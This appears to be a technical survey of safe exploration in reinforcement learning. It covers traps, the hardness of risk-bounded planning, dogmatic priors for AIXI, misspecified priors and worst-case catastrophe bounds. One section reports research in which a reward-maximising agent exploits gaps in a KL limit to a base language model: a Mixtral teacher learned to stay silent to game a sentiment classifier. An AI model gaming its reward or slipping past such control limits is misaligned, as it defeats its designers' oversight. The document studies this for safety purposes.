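A rich prior always contains environments of this kind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* accepts that the agent can then, at best, discover safe actions approximately. One proposal is to wait until the posterior is close to a simpler prior for which the process works, and to guarantee the agent's performance only from that point on. This would leave some risk from the environments that the simpler prior omits.

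### Finding the policy

Even when a suitable policy exists, finding it may take too long. If the environments have no traps, designers can use posterior sampling. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then updates the posterior and draws again. For an explicit list of small MDPs, this method runs in polynomial time, and its average performance approaches that of the Bayes-optimal policy.

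Posterior sampling is dangerous when there are traps. Suppose one action always gives half the maximum reward and reveals nothing about the environment. A second action gives the maximum reward forever in an environment with weight 1%, and leads to a trap in an environment with weight 99%. A Bayes-optimal agent never takes the second action. An agent that uses posterior sampling takes it as soon as it draws the unlikely environment, which has about a 63% chance of happening within 100 draws. Kosoy writes in *computational complexity of rl with traps* that posterior sampling is more or less guaranteed to walk into any trap given enough time.

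The same post reports that approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when there are traps, even if every environment in the list is deterministic. This holds for any error below some constant divided by the number of environments. The result doesn't settle whether cruder approximations are also hard to find. Even checking whether a given prior with traps is learnable is NP-hard. But the corresponding check for the expanding safety envelope takes polynomial time, because the number of separate regions in which the agent can end up never exceeds the number of states.

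The worst-case definition raises similar problems. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected reward in every environment of a finite list. If the reward is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this amounts to deciding whether some policy meets a worst-case risk limit. A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent sees only partly. For a finite horizon, the results are:

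| Kind of environment | One known environment | Worst case over a finite list |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed (MDP) | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Partly observed (POMDP) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Partly observed and deterministic | NP-complete | NP-complete |

An algorithm can solve a PSPACE problem using memory that grows polynomially with the input size, but it may need an enormous amount of time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these. They are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder.

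As the first row shows, a designer who knows the MDP can find the safest policy quickly, but the problem is PSPACE-complete if the designer has only a list of candidate MDPs. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) proves that, for partly observed environments, even finding an approximate answer is PSPACE-complete.

Averaging over a prior also makes the problem harder than planning in one known MDP. A weighted list of MDPs is equivalent to a single POMDP whose hidden state includes the identity of the environment, so the prior-relative problem belongs in the middle column of the table. If the environments are deterministic, the combined POMDP is too, apart from its random starting state. Bovy and colleagues use this property to show that the worst-case problem for such environments is still only NP-complete.

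*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* left open whether Bayes-optimal planning with traps is no harder than NP. If it were PSPACE-hard, Kosoy would expect much less from approximation algorithms. The problem is in NP for deterministic environments and a finite horizon, according to the last row of the table.

If the agent is restricted to simpler policies, the worst-case definition becomes harder to check than the average under a prior. Many problems that are NP-complete for a single POMDP belong to a class between NP and PSPACE when the designers take the worst case over a list of environments. This holds for policies that use only the latest observation and the time, and for policies with a small fixed memory.

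Removing the deadline can make the problem unsolvable. *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 result that no algorithm can compute, or even usefully approximate, the highest probability of eventually reaching a target state for every POMDP. Requiring the agent to eventually get home is a problem of this type if there is no time limit and the agent can only partly observe its state.

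The problem remains solvable if the agent sees the state and is uncertain only about which MDP on a finite list it is in. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, deciding whether the worst-case risk can approach zero is PSPACE-complete in general and takes polynomial time for any fixed number of environments. Approximating the lowest achievable risk when it is above zero takes much more computation, and their algorithm for this may need memory that grows doubly exponentially with the input size.

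These classifications describe the hardest inputs of each type. Designers can still solve small or well-structured problems exactly, as the robot example shows, but no general method is fast on every list of environments unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false.

### Learning in every computable environment

Cohen and colleagues study agents that must learn every computable environment. No agent can have vanishing regret in all of them, so they use a weaker standard. At each step, they compare the expected discounted future reward of the agent's policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with that of the best policy from the same point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between the two goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap's average over all steps so far goes to zero. Like other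 comparisons from the agent's current state, both definitions leave out past mistakes.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent called Inq that is strongly optimal, provided it does not plan further and further ahead as it ages. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers explorations of every length. Its choices have to be partly random because earlier work showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all these environments.

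The later paper proves that for any event, including such an agent's destruction, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. The proof relies on the No Heaven assumption, which is that in the true environment, the agent's prospects never approach near-maximal reward for almost all of the future it cares about. The assumption still allows occasional maximal rewards.

An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable type of situation in which a fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If destruction becomes inaccessible, the agent can no longer cause it by any such plan. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before it could no longer destroy itself.

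The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps returning. Suppose it tries some plan only ten times. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the eleventh attempt and then give maximal reward forever. A computer could calculate this environment too, so the agent's gap must go to zero there. But the agent never makes the eleventh attempt, so it never sees a difference between the two environments. In the second one it keeps passing up maximal reward, so its gap does not go to zero and it is not strongly optimal.

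If each attempt has at least probability ε of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε at 0.1%, the chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is below 1%. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. Either the event happens, or the situations that give access to it stop making up a steady share of the agent's time.

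The theorem applies in the limit and does not predict when the catastrophe will happen. It also requires a class broad enough to include the imaginary environment with a reward after the eleventh attempt. An agent whose designers exclude such environments has no reason to keep trying. The result is therefore a reason not to require optimality in every computable environment, and does not show that every capable learner destroys itself. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, accepting that he might be missing something valuable.

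A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, one action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The prior gives a 50% chance that this time never comes. Trying the second action at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the time will never come rises to about 99%, and the agent does better to stop trying. The agent may be wrong to stop, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but it also avoids the endless experiments that the theorem depends on.

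Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to ask for help when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. Mentee can still enter a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs, so its safety is not guaranteed.

Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, two weakly optimal agents and the mentor itself, and asked for help on about 7% of steps. Inq and the weakly optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Since this mentor never made a fatal mistake, the test does not show how Mentee would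 perform with a less reliable one.

### Whether to assume a learnable class

Most positive results avoid these difficulties by assuming that the true environment belongs to a learnable class. In the comments on an earlier version of the research agenda, Kosoy and a reader named Jessica debated whether a theory of intelligent agents should be based on vanishing regret, which requires this assumption, or only on Bayes-optimality, which does not.

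*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives several reasons to want a guarantee for individual environments. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over many possible worlds, but people live in only one, and nothing in the definition explains why the agent should do well there. Evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping from lions, yet humans can also design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee beyond a good average.

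A Bayes-optimal agent's prior can also prevent it from ever trying an action. If the agent starts with enough weight on the hypothesis that raising its left arm leads to disaster, it will never raise the arm and never find out if the hypothesis is wrong. Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry could not rule out every disaster either, but they learned a great deal by experimenting anyway.

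One can justify a learnable class by assuming that an agent that has studied the earlier layers of reality can safely explore the next one, such as a new technology. Small groups of people have seldom been able to do irreversible damage to everyone, and physicists knew enough to recognise the danger of nuclear weapons by the time they could build them.

The opposing argument is that the real world probably does not belong to such a class, so an algorithm that is safe only within it is not safe to run. People learned to avoid nuclear war by reasoning from knowledge they had gained in other ways, not by trying it, and the same is largely true of the ban on ozone-damaging chemicals. On this view, designers should keep both environments of the two-action example in the class, since either could be real, and focus on giving the agent a good prior. Humans may have good priors because evolution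 selected the ones that worked from among many.

Another weakness of the assumption about layers is that it may be no more than the assumption that the prior is learnable. Whether a layer is safe to explore depends on which other environments the agent still considers possible, so the assumption concerns the prior as a whole.

Even a class without traps may exclude the real world. An agent must use hypotheses simple enough to compute, and it cannot contain a complete model of a world that includes other agents as complex as itself. A regret bound that covers only the environments in the class gives no assurance when the true environment lies outside it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes reinforcement learning in this case as much less well understood than the corresponding problem in prediction, which has a rich theory.

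## Testing the average risk against a wrong prior

A policy can have a very low average risk under the prior and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the real environment. The prior may exclude the real environment, or give it so little weight that it hardly affects the average. The prior may also be wrong about actions the agent never tries, in which case no observation will correct it. The designers can't detect any of these errors from the average, because they calculate it with the same prior.

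The check is weakest when it uses the agent's own prior. An agent that minimises its average risk under a prior will look as safe under that prior as any policy can, however wrong the prior is. The designers can instead use a prior that expresses their own uncertainty, which is how Marklund and colleagues interpret the prior. This includes uncertainty about dynamics that the designers could in principle write down exactly but have not had time to. The designers' prior can still be wrong, and it may share the errors of the agent's prior if the same people wrote both.

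### How far a fixed policy's average can move

Take a fixed policy π and two priors, w and w′. The *total variation distance* d between the priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of environments. If w gives ten environments 10% each, and w′ differs only in giving one of them 11% and another 9%, d is 1%.

Replacing w with w′ changes the policy's average risk by

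Σ [w′(ν) − w(ν)] × r(π, ν), summing over all ν in M.

Some environments gain weight and others lose it. Both priors sum to 1, so the total gain equals the total loss, and each equals d. No risk exceeds 1, so the environments that gain weight add at most d to the average. Those that lose weight cannot raise it, so the average rises by at most d. By the same argument, it falls by at most d. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) uses the more general fact that if two experiments differ only in their priors, the probability of any event differs by at most the distance between the priors.

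Designers can also describe their doubts by deciding how much of the prior they trust. They keep a share 1 − η of it and let an arbitrary prior replace the remaining share η. Statisticians call the result a *contaminated* prior. *Regularized e-processes* (2024) gives the formula for the highest average, which for catastrophe risk is

(1 − η) × (old average) + η × (worst-case risk).

The worst-case risk appears because the replacement prior could put all its weight on the most dangerous environment. Designers who fear they have left environments out must include those environments when they calculate the worst case.

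The table starts from an average risk of 0.01%.

| Share of the prior replaced (η) | Highest average if the worst-case risk is 100% | Highest average if the worst-case risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.0105% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 1.01% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 10.01% | 0.51% |

With η at 1% and a worst-case risk of 100%, the trusted part of the prior contributes 0.0099% and the replaced part contributes 1%, so an error in 1% of the prior multiplies the risk by about 100. The total variation bound is almost the same, 0.01% + 1%, because a contaminated prior is never further than η from the original. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) defines both kinds of neighbourhood. The total variation neighbourhood is slightly larger because it also includes priors that take weight only from the safest environments.

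When the worst-case risk is 100%, the highest average is at least η, the share of the prior that the designers cannot vouch for. That share must therefore be smaller than the tolerance. To guarantee a risk of one in a million, they would have to be sure of all but a millionth of their prior. Even a loose worst-case bound makes this much easier. If the designers can show that the risk is at most 5% in every environment, an error in 1% of the prior raises the average only to 0.06%.

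If the prior describes how nature draws environments, the designers can try to estimate it from a sample. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a simple method works for rows of slot machines whose payout rates come from independent Beta distributions, a standard two-parameter family. The number of sampled environments needed for their guarantee grows with 1/d², where d is the error, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes 10,000 times as many. They also assume that the designers have picked the right family of distributions. If the prior expresses a belief instead of a frequency, the designers can't estimate it by sampling environments.

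### When the prior also determines the policy

These bounds assume that the policy stays the same. An agent that plans or learns with the prior will behave differently if the prior changes.

The effect is small if the agent minimises only average risk. Suppose it uses w′ when w is correct. The best policy for w has an average risk at most d higher under w′ than under w, and the agent's policy does at least as well under w′. The agent's average risk under w is at most d higher than under w′, so it is at most 2d above the lowest that any policy could achieve, however long the run.

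An agent that maximises reward has no such protection. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while a gamble gives 1 at every step in some environments and ends in catastrophe, with no further reward, in the others. If the prior puts slightly less than half its weight on the good environments, the agent takes the safe action and its risk is zero. Raising that weight to slightly more than half makes the agent gamble, with nearly a 50% chance of catastrophe, however small the difference between the two priors.

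Simchowitz and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to algorithms whose choices change gradually with the posterior. The main example is posterior sampling (Thompson sampling). If the agent draws n environments from its posterior at each step, the probability of any set of histories changes by at most 2nHd over a horizon of H steps. This bound applies directly to catastrophe risk because a catastrophe is a set of histories. It covers environments with hidden states and does not assume that mistakes are reversible. The corresponding bound on lost reward is 2nH²dB, where B is the range of possible rewards at each step.

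The factor H makes the bound much weaker than the one for a fixed policy. With one draw per step and priors 0.01% apart, the risk can change by up to 20 percentage points over 1,000 steps. With priors 1% apart, the bound reaches 100% after 50 steps.

This growth with the horizon can happen. In another of their examples, one action pays 1/2 and, under the correct prior, a second action certainly pays 0. The wrong prior gives the second action a small chance, say 0.1%, of paying 1. An agent with the correct prior never takes the second action. An agent with the wrong prior has a 0.1% chance of taking it at each step, and learns nothing about it from taking the first action. Over 100 steps, the chance that it takes the second action at least once is 9.5%, or 95 times the distance between the priors. If the second action is fatal, the wrong prior raises the agent's catastrophe risk from zero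 to 9.5%.

A wrong prior can also make posterior sampling explore too little. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that if the prior gives the best action a very low probability of being best, the agent may try it so rarely that the agent's average loss per step never approaches zero.

### A true environment with little weight or none

An agent whose prior gives the true environment too little weight can still learn if it can gather evidence safely. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a bag of 102 coins, where one always lands heads and the rest are fair. If someone picks a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads, the probability that it is the unfair coin rises from about 1% to about 91%.

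Now suppose the person wrongly believes that the bag holds a million coins. After ten heads, they put the probability at only 0.1%. After thirty, they put it at 99.9%. Although they overestimated the number of coins by a factor of nearly 10,000, they need only about 13 extra flips to become equally confident. But if they had to stake their life on the coin after the tenth flip, the later flips would come too late to help. Before any evidence arrives, the only upper bound on the risk in the true environment is the average risk divided by that environment's weight, and this bound is useless when the weight is tiny.

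If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood. Under some technical conditions, the posterior instead settles on the model in the class that is closest to the truth, meaning the one with the lowest *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to its probability under the model.

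The closest model can be accurate about ordinary outcomes and badly wrong about rare ones. Owhadi and colleagues consider someone who fits a bell curve to data from a different distribution. With enough data, the fitted curve has the correct mean and standard deviation, and it gives a result at least six standard deviations from the mean a probability of about two in a billion. Other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation give that result a probability of up to 1 in 36, which is 14 million times higher. They acknowledge that a modest amount of data would expose a mismatch this extreme. A distribution that resembles a bell curve near the middle but has somewhat fatter tails is harder to detect, and rare extreme outcomes often cause catastrophes.

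An agent's actions also determine what data it receives. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study posterior sampling with two actions and two models, both of which may be wrong. In one example, a firm chooses between a high price, which truly earns a profit of 5, and a low price, which earns 8. Model A predicts profits of 5 and 3, so the high price is better under A. Model B predicts 2 and 8, so the low price is better under B. Sales at the high price support A, and sales at the low price support B. The firm eventually becomes convinced of one model, and chance determines which. If it settles on A, it charges the high price forever and never learns that the low price earns more.

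If the data from each model's preferred action support the other model, the agent instead switches between the models forever. If one of the actions carries even a small risk of catastrophe each time, the agent's total risk approaches 100% as the run gets longer, because it keeps returning to that action. Dai and colleagues classify every case for two models with normally distributed rewards. For larger classes, they prove only sufficient conditions for one outcome or the other.

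### The dogmatic prior

Giving every possible environment some weight is not enough to guard against a wrong prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, whose prior covers every computable environment. For almost any behaviour, there is a prior of this kind that makes AIXI stick to it.

The construction starts with an ordinary prior that gives every computable environment some weight. Averaging the environments with these weights produces a single combined environment, the ordinary mixture. The rest of the construction has three steps:

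1. Choose any policy that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε.
2. Define a punishing world. While the agent follows the chosen policy, this world produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture. As soon as the agent does anything else, the reward is 0 forever.
3. Give the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

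The weights add up to less than 1, which Leike and Hutter's definition allows. Only their ratio matters. The punishing world has a share of

(1/2) / (1/2 + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε)

of the total. With ε at 0.01, this is about 99%.

The agent now has to decide whether to depart from the chosen policy. Leike and Hutter scale expected future reward to lie between 0 and 1. Departing is worth 0 in the punishing world and at most 1 in the ordinary mixture, so its expected value is at most

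1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. Obeying is worth the same in both, because the punishing world copies the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent obeys. If obeying is worth more than ε, it is the only optimal choice.

While the agent obeys the policy, experience does not reduce the punishing world's share of the agent's belief. Both parts of the prior predict the agent's observations equally well, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same factor, and the punishing world still has a share of 1/(1 + ε) after a million steps. The agent departs from the policy only if the future reward it expects from obeying falls to about ε or below, because it then has little reward to lose.

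The chosen policy can be very poor. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right. Random guessing would average 1/2 point per digit, compared with the policy's 1/3. Similarly, an agent in front of a row of slot machines can stay forever at any machine that pays something.

The theorem has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward succeeds at prediction, because punishment in the distant future does not deter it. A Bayes-optimal agent also learns to act optimally if it can recover from any mistake in every environment in its class and if it looks further ahead as time passes.

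Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic prior is an unnatural choice, but they found no convincing rule that excludes it. AIXI's usual prior gives an environment more weight if a short program can describe it, so the weights depend on the programming language. One possible rule is that programs must translate easily between the chosen language and some reference language, but the dogmatic prior does quite well on this test. With ε at 1%, translation in one direction takes only seven extra bits. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the chosen policy's program, and the program for "do nothing" is short. The rule also leaves open which reference language to use.

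The dogmatic prior gives the chosen policy the same average catastrophe risk as the ordinary mixture does, but it is wrong about the risk of the alternatives, and this error can lead to harm. Suppose the policy keeps a relief valve shut, with a 30% risk of an explosion, when opening the valve would be harmless. If zero reward forever counts as a catastrophe, the prior gives opening the valve a risk of about 99%. A designer who compares the averages will conclude that the valve should stay shut.

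### A fatal action that looks harmless

The opposite error is more dangerous. Leike and Hutter also use a heaven-or-hell world, where the first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0. They give this world a weight of 99.9% and spread the remaining 0.1% over all computable environments. An agent with this prior takes the action it expects to be good. Its average risk under the prior is at most 0.1%, because that action carries no risk in the favoured world.

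If the real environment is the same except that the two actions are swapped, the agent's risk is 100%. The swapped environment is computable, so the prior gives it some weight, but far too little to matter.

A prior that puts 99.9% of its weight on the swapped world gives the same policy the opposite rating, an average risk of at least 99.9%. Both priors give positive weight to every computable environment, a practice that statisticians call Cromwell's rule. Designers can therefore follow the rule and still calculate almost any average risk for a given policy.

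### What the agent learns on its own path

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that a bad prior matters less as data accumulate, which is largely true for prediction. If the prior gives the true environment positive weight, a Bayesian agent's estimate of the reward its own policy will earn converges to the correct value with probability 1. Leike and Hutter call this on-policy convergence, and it holds for AIXI even with a dogmatic prior.

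The guarantee covers only what the agent observes. An agent with a dogmatic prior correctly predicts the results of obeying, and its false belief about disobedience never affects those predictions. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept that Dai and colleagues trace to Fudenberg and Levine (1993). In such an equilibrium, everyone's beliefs are correct about what happens but may be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

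Convergence also takes time, so it cannot protect an agent whose first action may be fatal. An agent that has behaved safely for years may face the same difficulty when it considers a new action. Its record is good evidence about the actions it has taken in the situations it has met, but if that record does not bear on the new action, the agent is still relying on its original prior.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier conjecture that AIXI would almost surely learn to act optimally in any computable environment, and cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case where it does not. Forcing the agent to explore would remove the prior's lasting influence, but Leike and Hutter point out that the agent would then have to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

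### When similar priors lead to different posteriors

The total variation bound applies to the average risk before the agent has any data. Once the agent has data, the designers will want to average over the posterior, and two almost identical priors can produce very different posteriors.

If a prior gives no weight to distributions close to the true one, moving a millionth of its weight onto the truth produces a new prior at a distance of one in a million from the old one. Under standard conditions, the new prior's posterior concentrates on the truth as data accumulate, but the old prior's posterior never puts any weight near it.

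Owhadi and colleagues prove a more extreme result for continuous measurements. They start with an ordinary Bayesian model and allow each distribution in it to change by a small total variation distance. If the measurements are precise enough, some such change will move the posterior estimate of any chosen quantity to either end of the range that the original model allowed, no matter how much data there is. They call such inference *brittle*. The result requires the probability of any exact reading to shrink to zero as precision improves, as it does in most standard models for continuous data.

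They illustrate the mechanism with a single reading of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is a family of distributions, some concentrated near 0, some near 1 and others in between, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. They then make readings within a tiny interval around 0.5 a billion times less likely under every distribution except those concentrated very near 1. This hardly changes any of the distributions, because the interval is narrow. But the reading fell inside it, so only the distributions very near 1 can now plausibly explain the data, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

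Another calculation concerns the probability that a measurement exceeds 0.75, which could stand for a danger threshold. The analysts specify in advance only that the mean of the unknown distribution is 0.375 on average. Before any data arrive, the estimate can be at most 50%. If every distribution in the model gave the observed data the same probability, this limit would stay at 50%, but the analysts would learn nothing from the data. If those probabilities can differ from a reference value by a factor of 2 in either direction, the limit rises to 80%. With a factor of 10, it is about 99%. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that making a model able to learn from data makes it less robust. In a longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove that models can be brittle even if they match the true distribution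 exactly in any finite number of respects.

These results do not apply to every Bayesian agent. Inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as with the coins, although a continuous system recorded on a very fine grid can still be brittle. The damaging changes also depend on the data, so someone who had to choose the tiny interval before the measurement would seldom put it in the right place. Owhadi and colleagues answer that sensitivity analysis always means finding the worst prior given the data, but they accept that robustness can be measured in other ways.

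Simchowitz and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for priors over the same environments. If the data come from an environment drawn from one of the priors, the average distance between the two posteriors is at most twice the distance between the priors. With priors 1% apart, for example, there is at most a 4% chance that the posteriors differ by more than 50%. But this guarantee is again an average over a prior, so it offers little protection if the real environment is one to which that prior gives little weight.

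### Staying close to a model of a trusted policy

Designers can run into the same problem when they are uncertain about a person's behaviour instead of the environment. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually limit how far the agent can move from a base policy, a model that predicts human text. They hope that an agent that stays close to a model of trusted people will not do anything those people would never do. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian model of the trusted people.

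The usual limit is on the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the base policy, with actions drawn from the agent's policy. KL divergences do not behave like ordinary distances. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the model gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, and an agent that copies the model has zero divergence from it. But the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action they never take.

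An agent that maximises reward can make such an action far more likely. Raising the probability of an action from p to 1 takes ln(1/p) nats. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can guarantee a sequence of actions that has a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the model, or raise the probability of a one-in-a-million sequence to about 76%. A low probability of catastrophe under the base policy therefore gives little assurance of safety if the agent has a reason to seek the catastrophe out.

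Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian imitator always leaves such opportunities. Their imitator considers every computable model of the trusted people and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each model has a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event cannot reduce this share, just as obedience cannot reduce the weight of the punishing world. The agent can wait for the event and then follow the high-reward policy while diverging from the imitator by no more than 20 bits, or about 14 nats. If the reward is a flawed measure of what the designers want, that policy may be the one they were trying to prevent.

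More training data help very little. The agent's penalty rises only with the complexity of the simplest event that has not happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Unmodified Mixtral played the student and served as the base policy. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (the short pieces of text a language model processes).

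With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget early on to establish the silence, and staying silent after that used almost none. With 10 nats, the teacher went silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

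Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept responding to remarks with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within its budget relative to the model but diverged by more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A developer who looks only at the average divergence per token would miss this, because that average falls as the conversation gets longer.

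The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out, even under a fairly tight limit. It does not confirm the theorem's premise that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is simple regardless of the reward it earns. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose limiting each action by the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it, though they knew of no practical way to compute this.

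## Checking whether a worst-case bound leaves the agent anything to do

A uniform bound on catastrophe risk does not depend on a prior, so designers cannot misjudge whether a policy meets it by choosing the wrong prior. But the bound must hold in every environment in the class, however far-fetched. In a broad class, almost any action is fatal in some environment, so a policy may be able to meet the bound only by doing almost nothing. If doing nothing is also fatal in some environment, possibly no policy can meet the bound.

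### The lifetime limit on untried actions

Suppose the class contains a benign environment, in which nothing the agent does causes a catastrophe, and a fatal twin. The twin gives every observation the same probability as the benign environment until the agent takes a particular action it has never tried, and then a catastrophe follows.

Until that moment, every history has the same probability in both environments, so the policy is equally likely to take the action in either. In the twin, taking it is the only way to cause a catastrophe. Therefore

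r(π, fatal twin) = P(π ever takes the action in the benign environment).

A uniform bound keeps the left side at or below ε, so the right side cannot exceed ε either. With ε at 0.1%, the agent must have at least a 99.9% chance of never trying the action, even where the action is harmless. This limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it is the same whether the agent runs for ten steps or a million.

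The limit is looser if the action is less deadly. If the action is fatal in the twin with probability q, the chance of ever trying it can be as high as ε/q, which is 1% when q is 10%.

Now suppose the agent has nine untried actions and ε is again 0.1%. If each action has its own fatal twin, the agent can try each with a probability of at most 0.1%, so the chance that it ever tries any of them is at most 0.9%. The chance reaches 0.9% only if the agent never tries more than one of them in the same run. If a single environment makes all nine fatal, the chance that the agent ever tries any of them is at most 0.1%.

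Separate twins restrict the agent much less when there are many actions. An agent that picks one of 1,000 untried actions at random and sticks with it has only a 0.1% risk in each twin, so it satisfies the bound even though it always acts. Adding one environment in which all 1,000 actions are fatal raises the agent's worst-case risk to 100%.

A prior-relative limit counts each environment's risk in proportion to its weight. If each of the nine twins has a weight of 0.01%, and no other environment is dangerous, an agent can try all nine actions with an average risk of 0.09%. A uniform bound doesn't depend on the weights, so a twin with a weight of one in a trillion restricts the agent as much as one with a weight of a half.

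The limit may apply even to familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. If the environment can change over time, an action that was safe in some state may not be safe there later. A broad enough class contains an environment in which an action is harmless 999 times and fatal the next, so the argument about fatal twins applies to the thousandth use of the action as well as the first.

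### Why evidence may not relax the limit

Until the agent tries the action, the benign environment and its fatal twin predict every observation equally well. Waiting therefore provides no evidence about which is real, just as obedience provided no evidence against the punishing world in the dogmatic prior.

Trying other actions doesn't help either if the class contains every combination of safe and fatal actions. Even after the agent has found eight of the nine actions harmless, the class still contains an environment in which those eight are harmless and the ninth is fatal.

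Evidence from one action can help the agent judge another if the class links their outcomes. For example, the agent may control a boiler that bursts at 100 bar, and each notch on the dial may add at most 5 bar in every environment in the class. If the gauge is accurate and reads 60 bar at notch 3, the pressure at notch 4 cannot exceed 65 bar, so the agent can safely turn the dial up one notch, read the gauge again and decide whether to continue. But if the class includes an environment where the pressure jumps from 60 to 100 bar at notch 4, the reading at notch 3 no longer shows that notch 4 is safe. The designers need a reason, such as the physics of the boiler, to exclude that environment.

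Warning signs are another kind of link. Suppose an instrument shows a warning in 99% of independent readings when an action is fatal, and never when it is safe. An agent that acts after one clear reading has a 1% risk in the fatal environment, which is too high for a tolerance of 0.1%. After two clear readings, the risk is 0.01%. This calculation fails if the class includes an environment where the instrument is stuck, like the faulty depot gauge.

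### When waiting is dangerous

An agent that always takes some default action, such as staying still, satisfies the bound only if its risk is at most ε in every environment in the class. Staying still is safe for a robot on a charger, but not for an autopilot in flight or an insulin pump. Likewise, an agent that always defers to a mentor satisfies the bound only if the mentor's risk is at most ε in every environment in the class.

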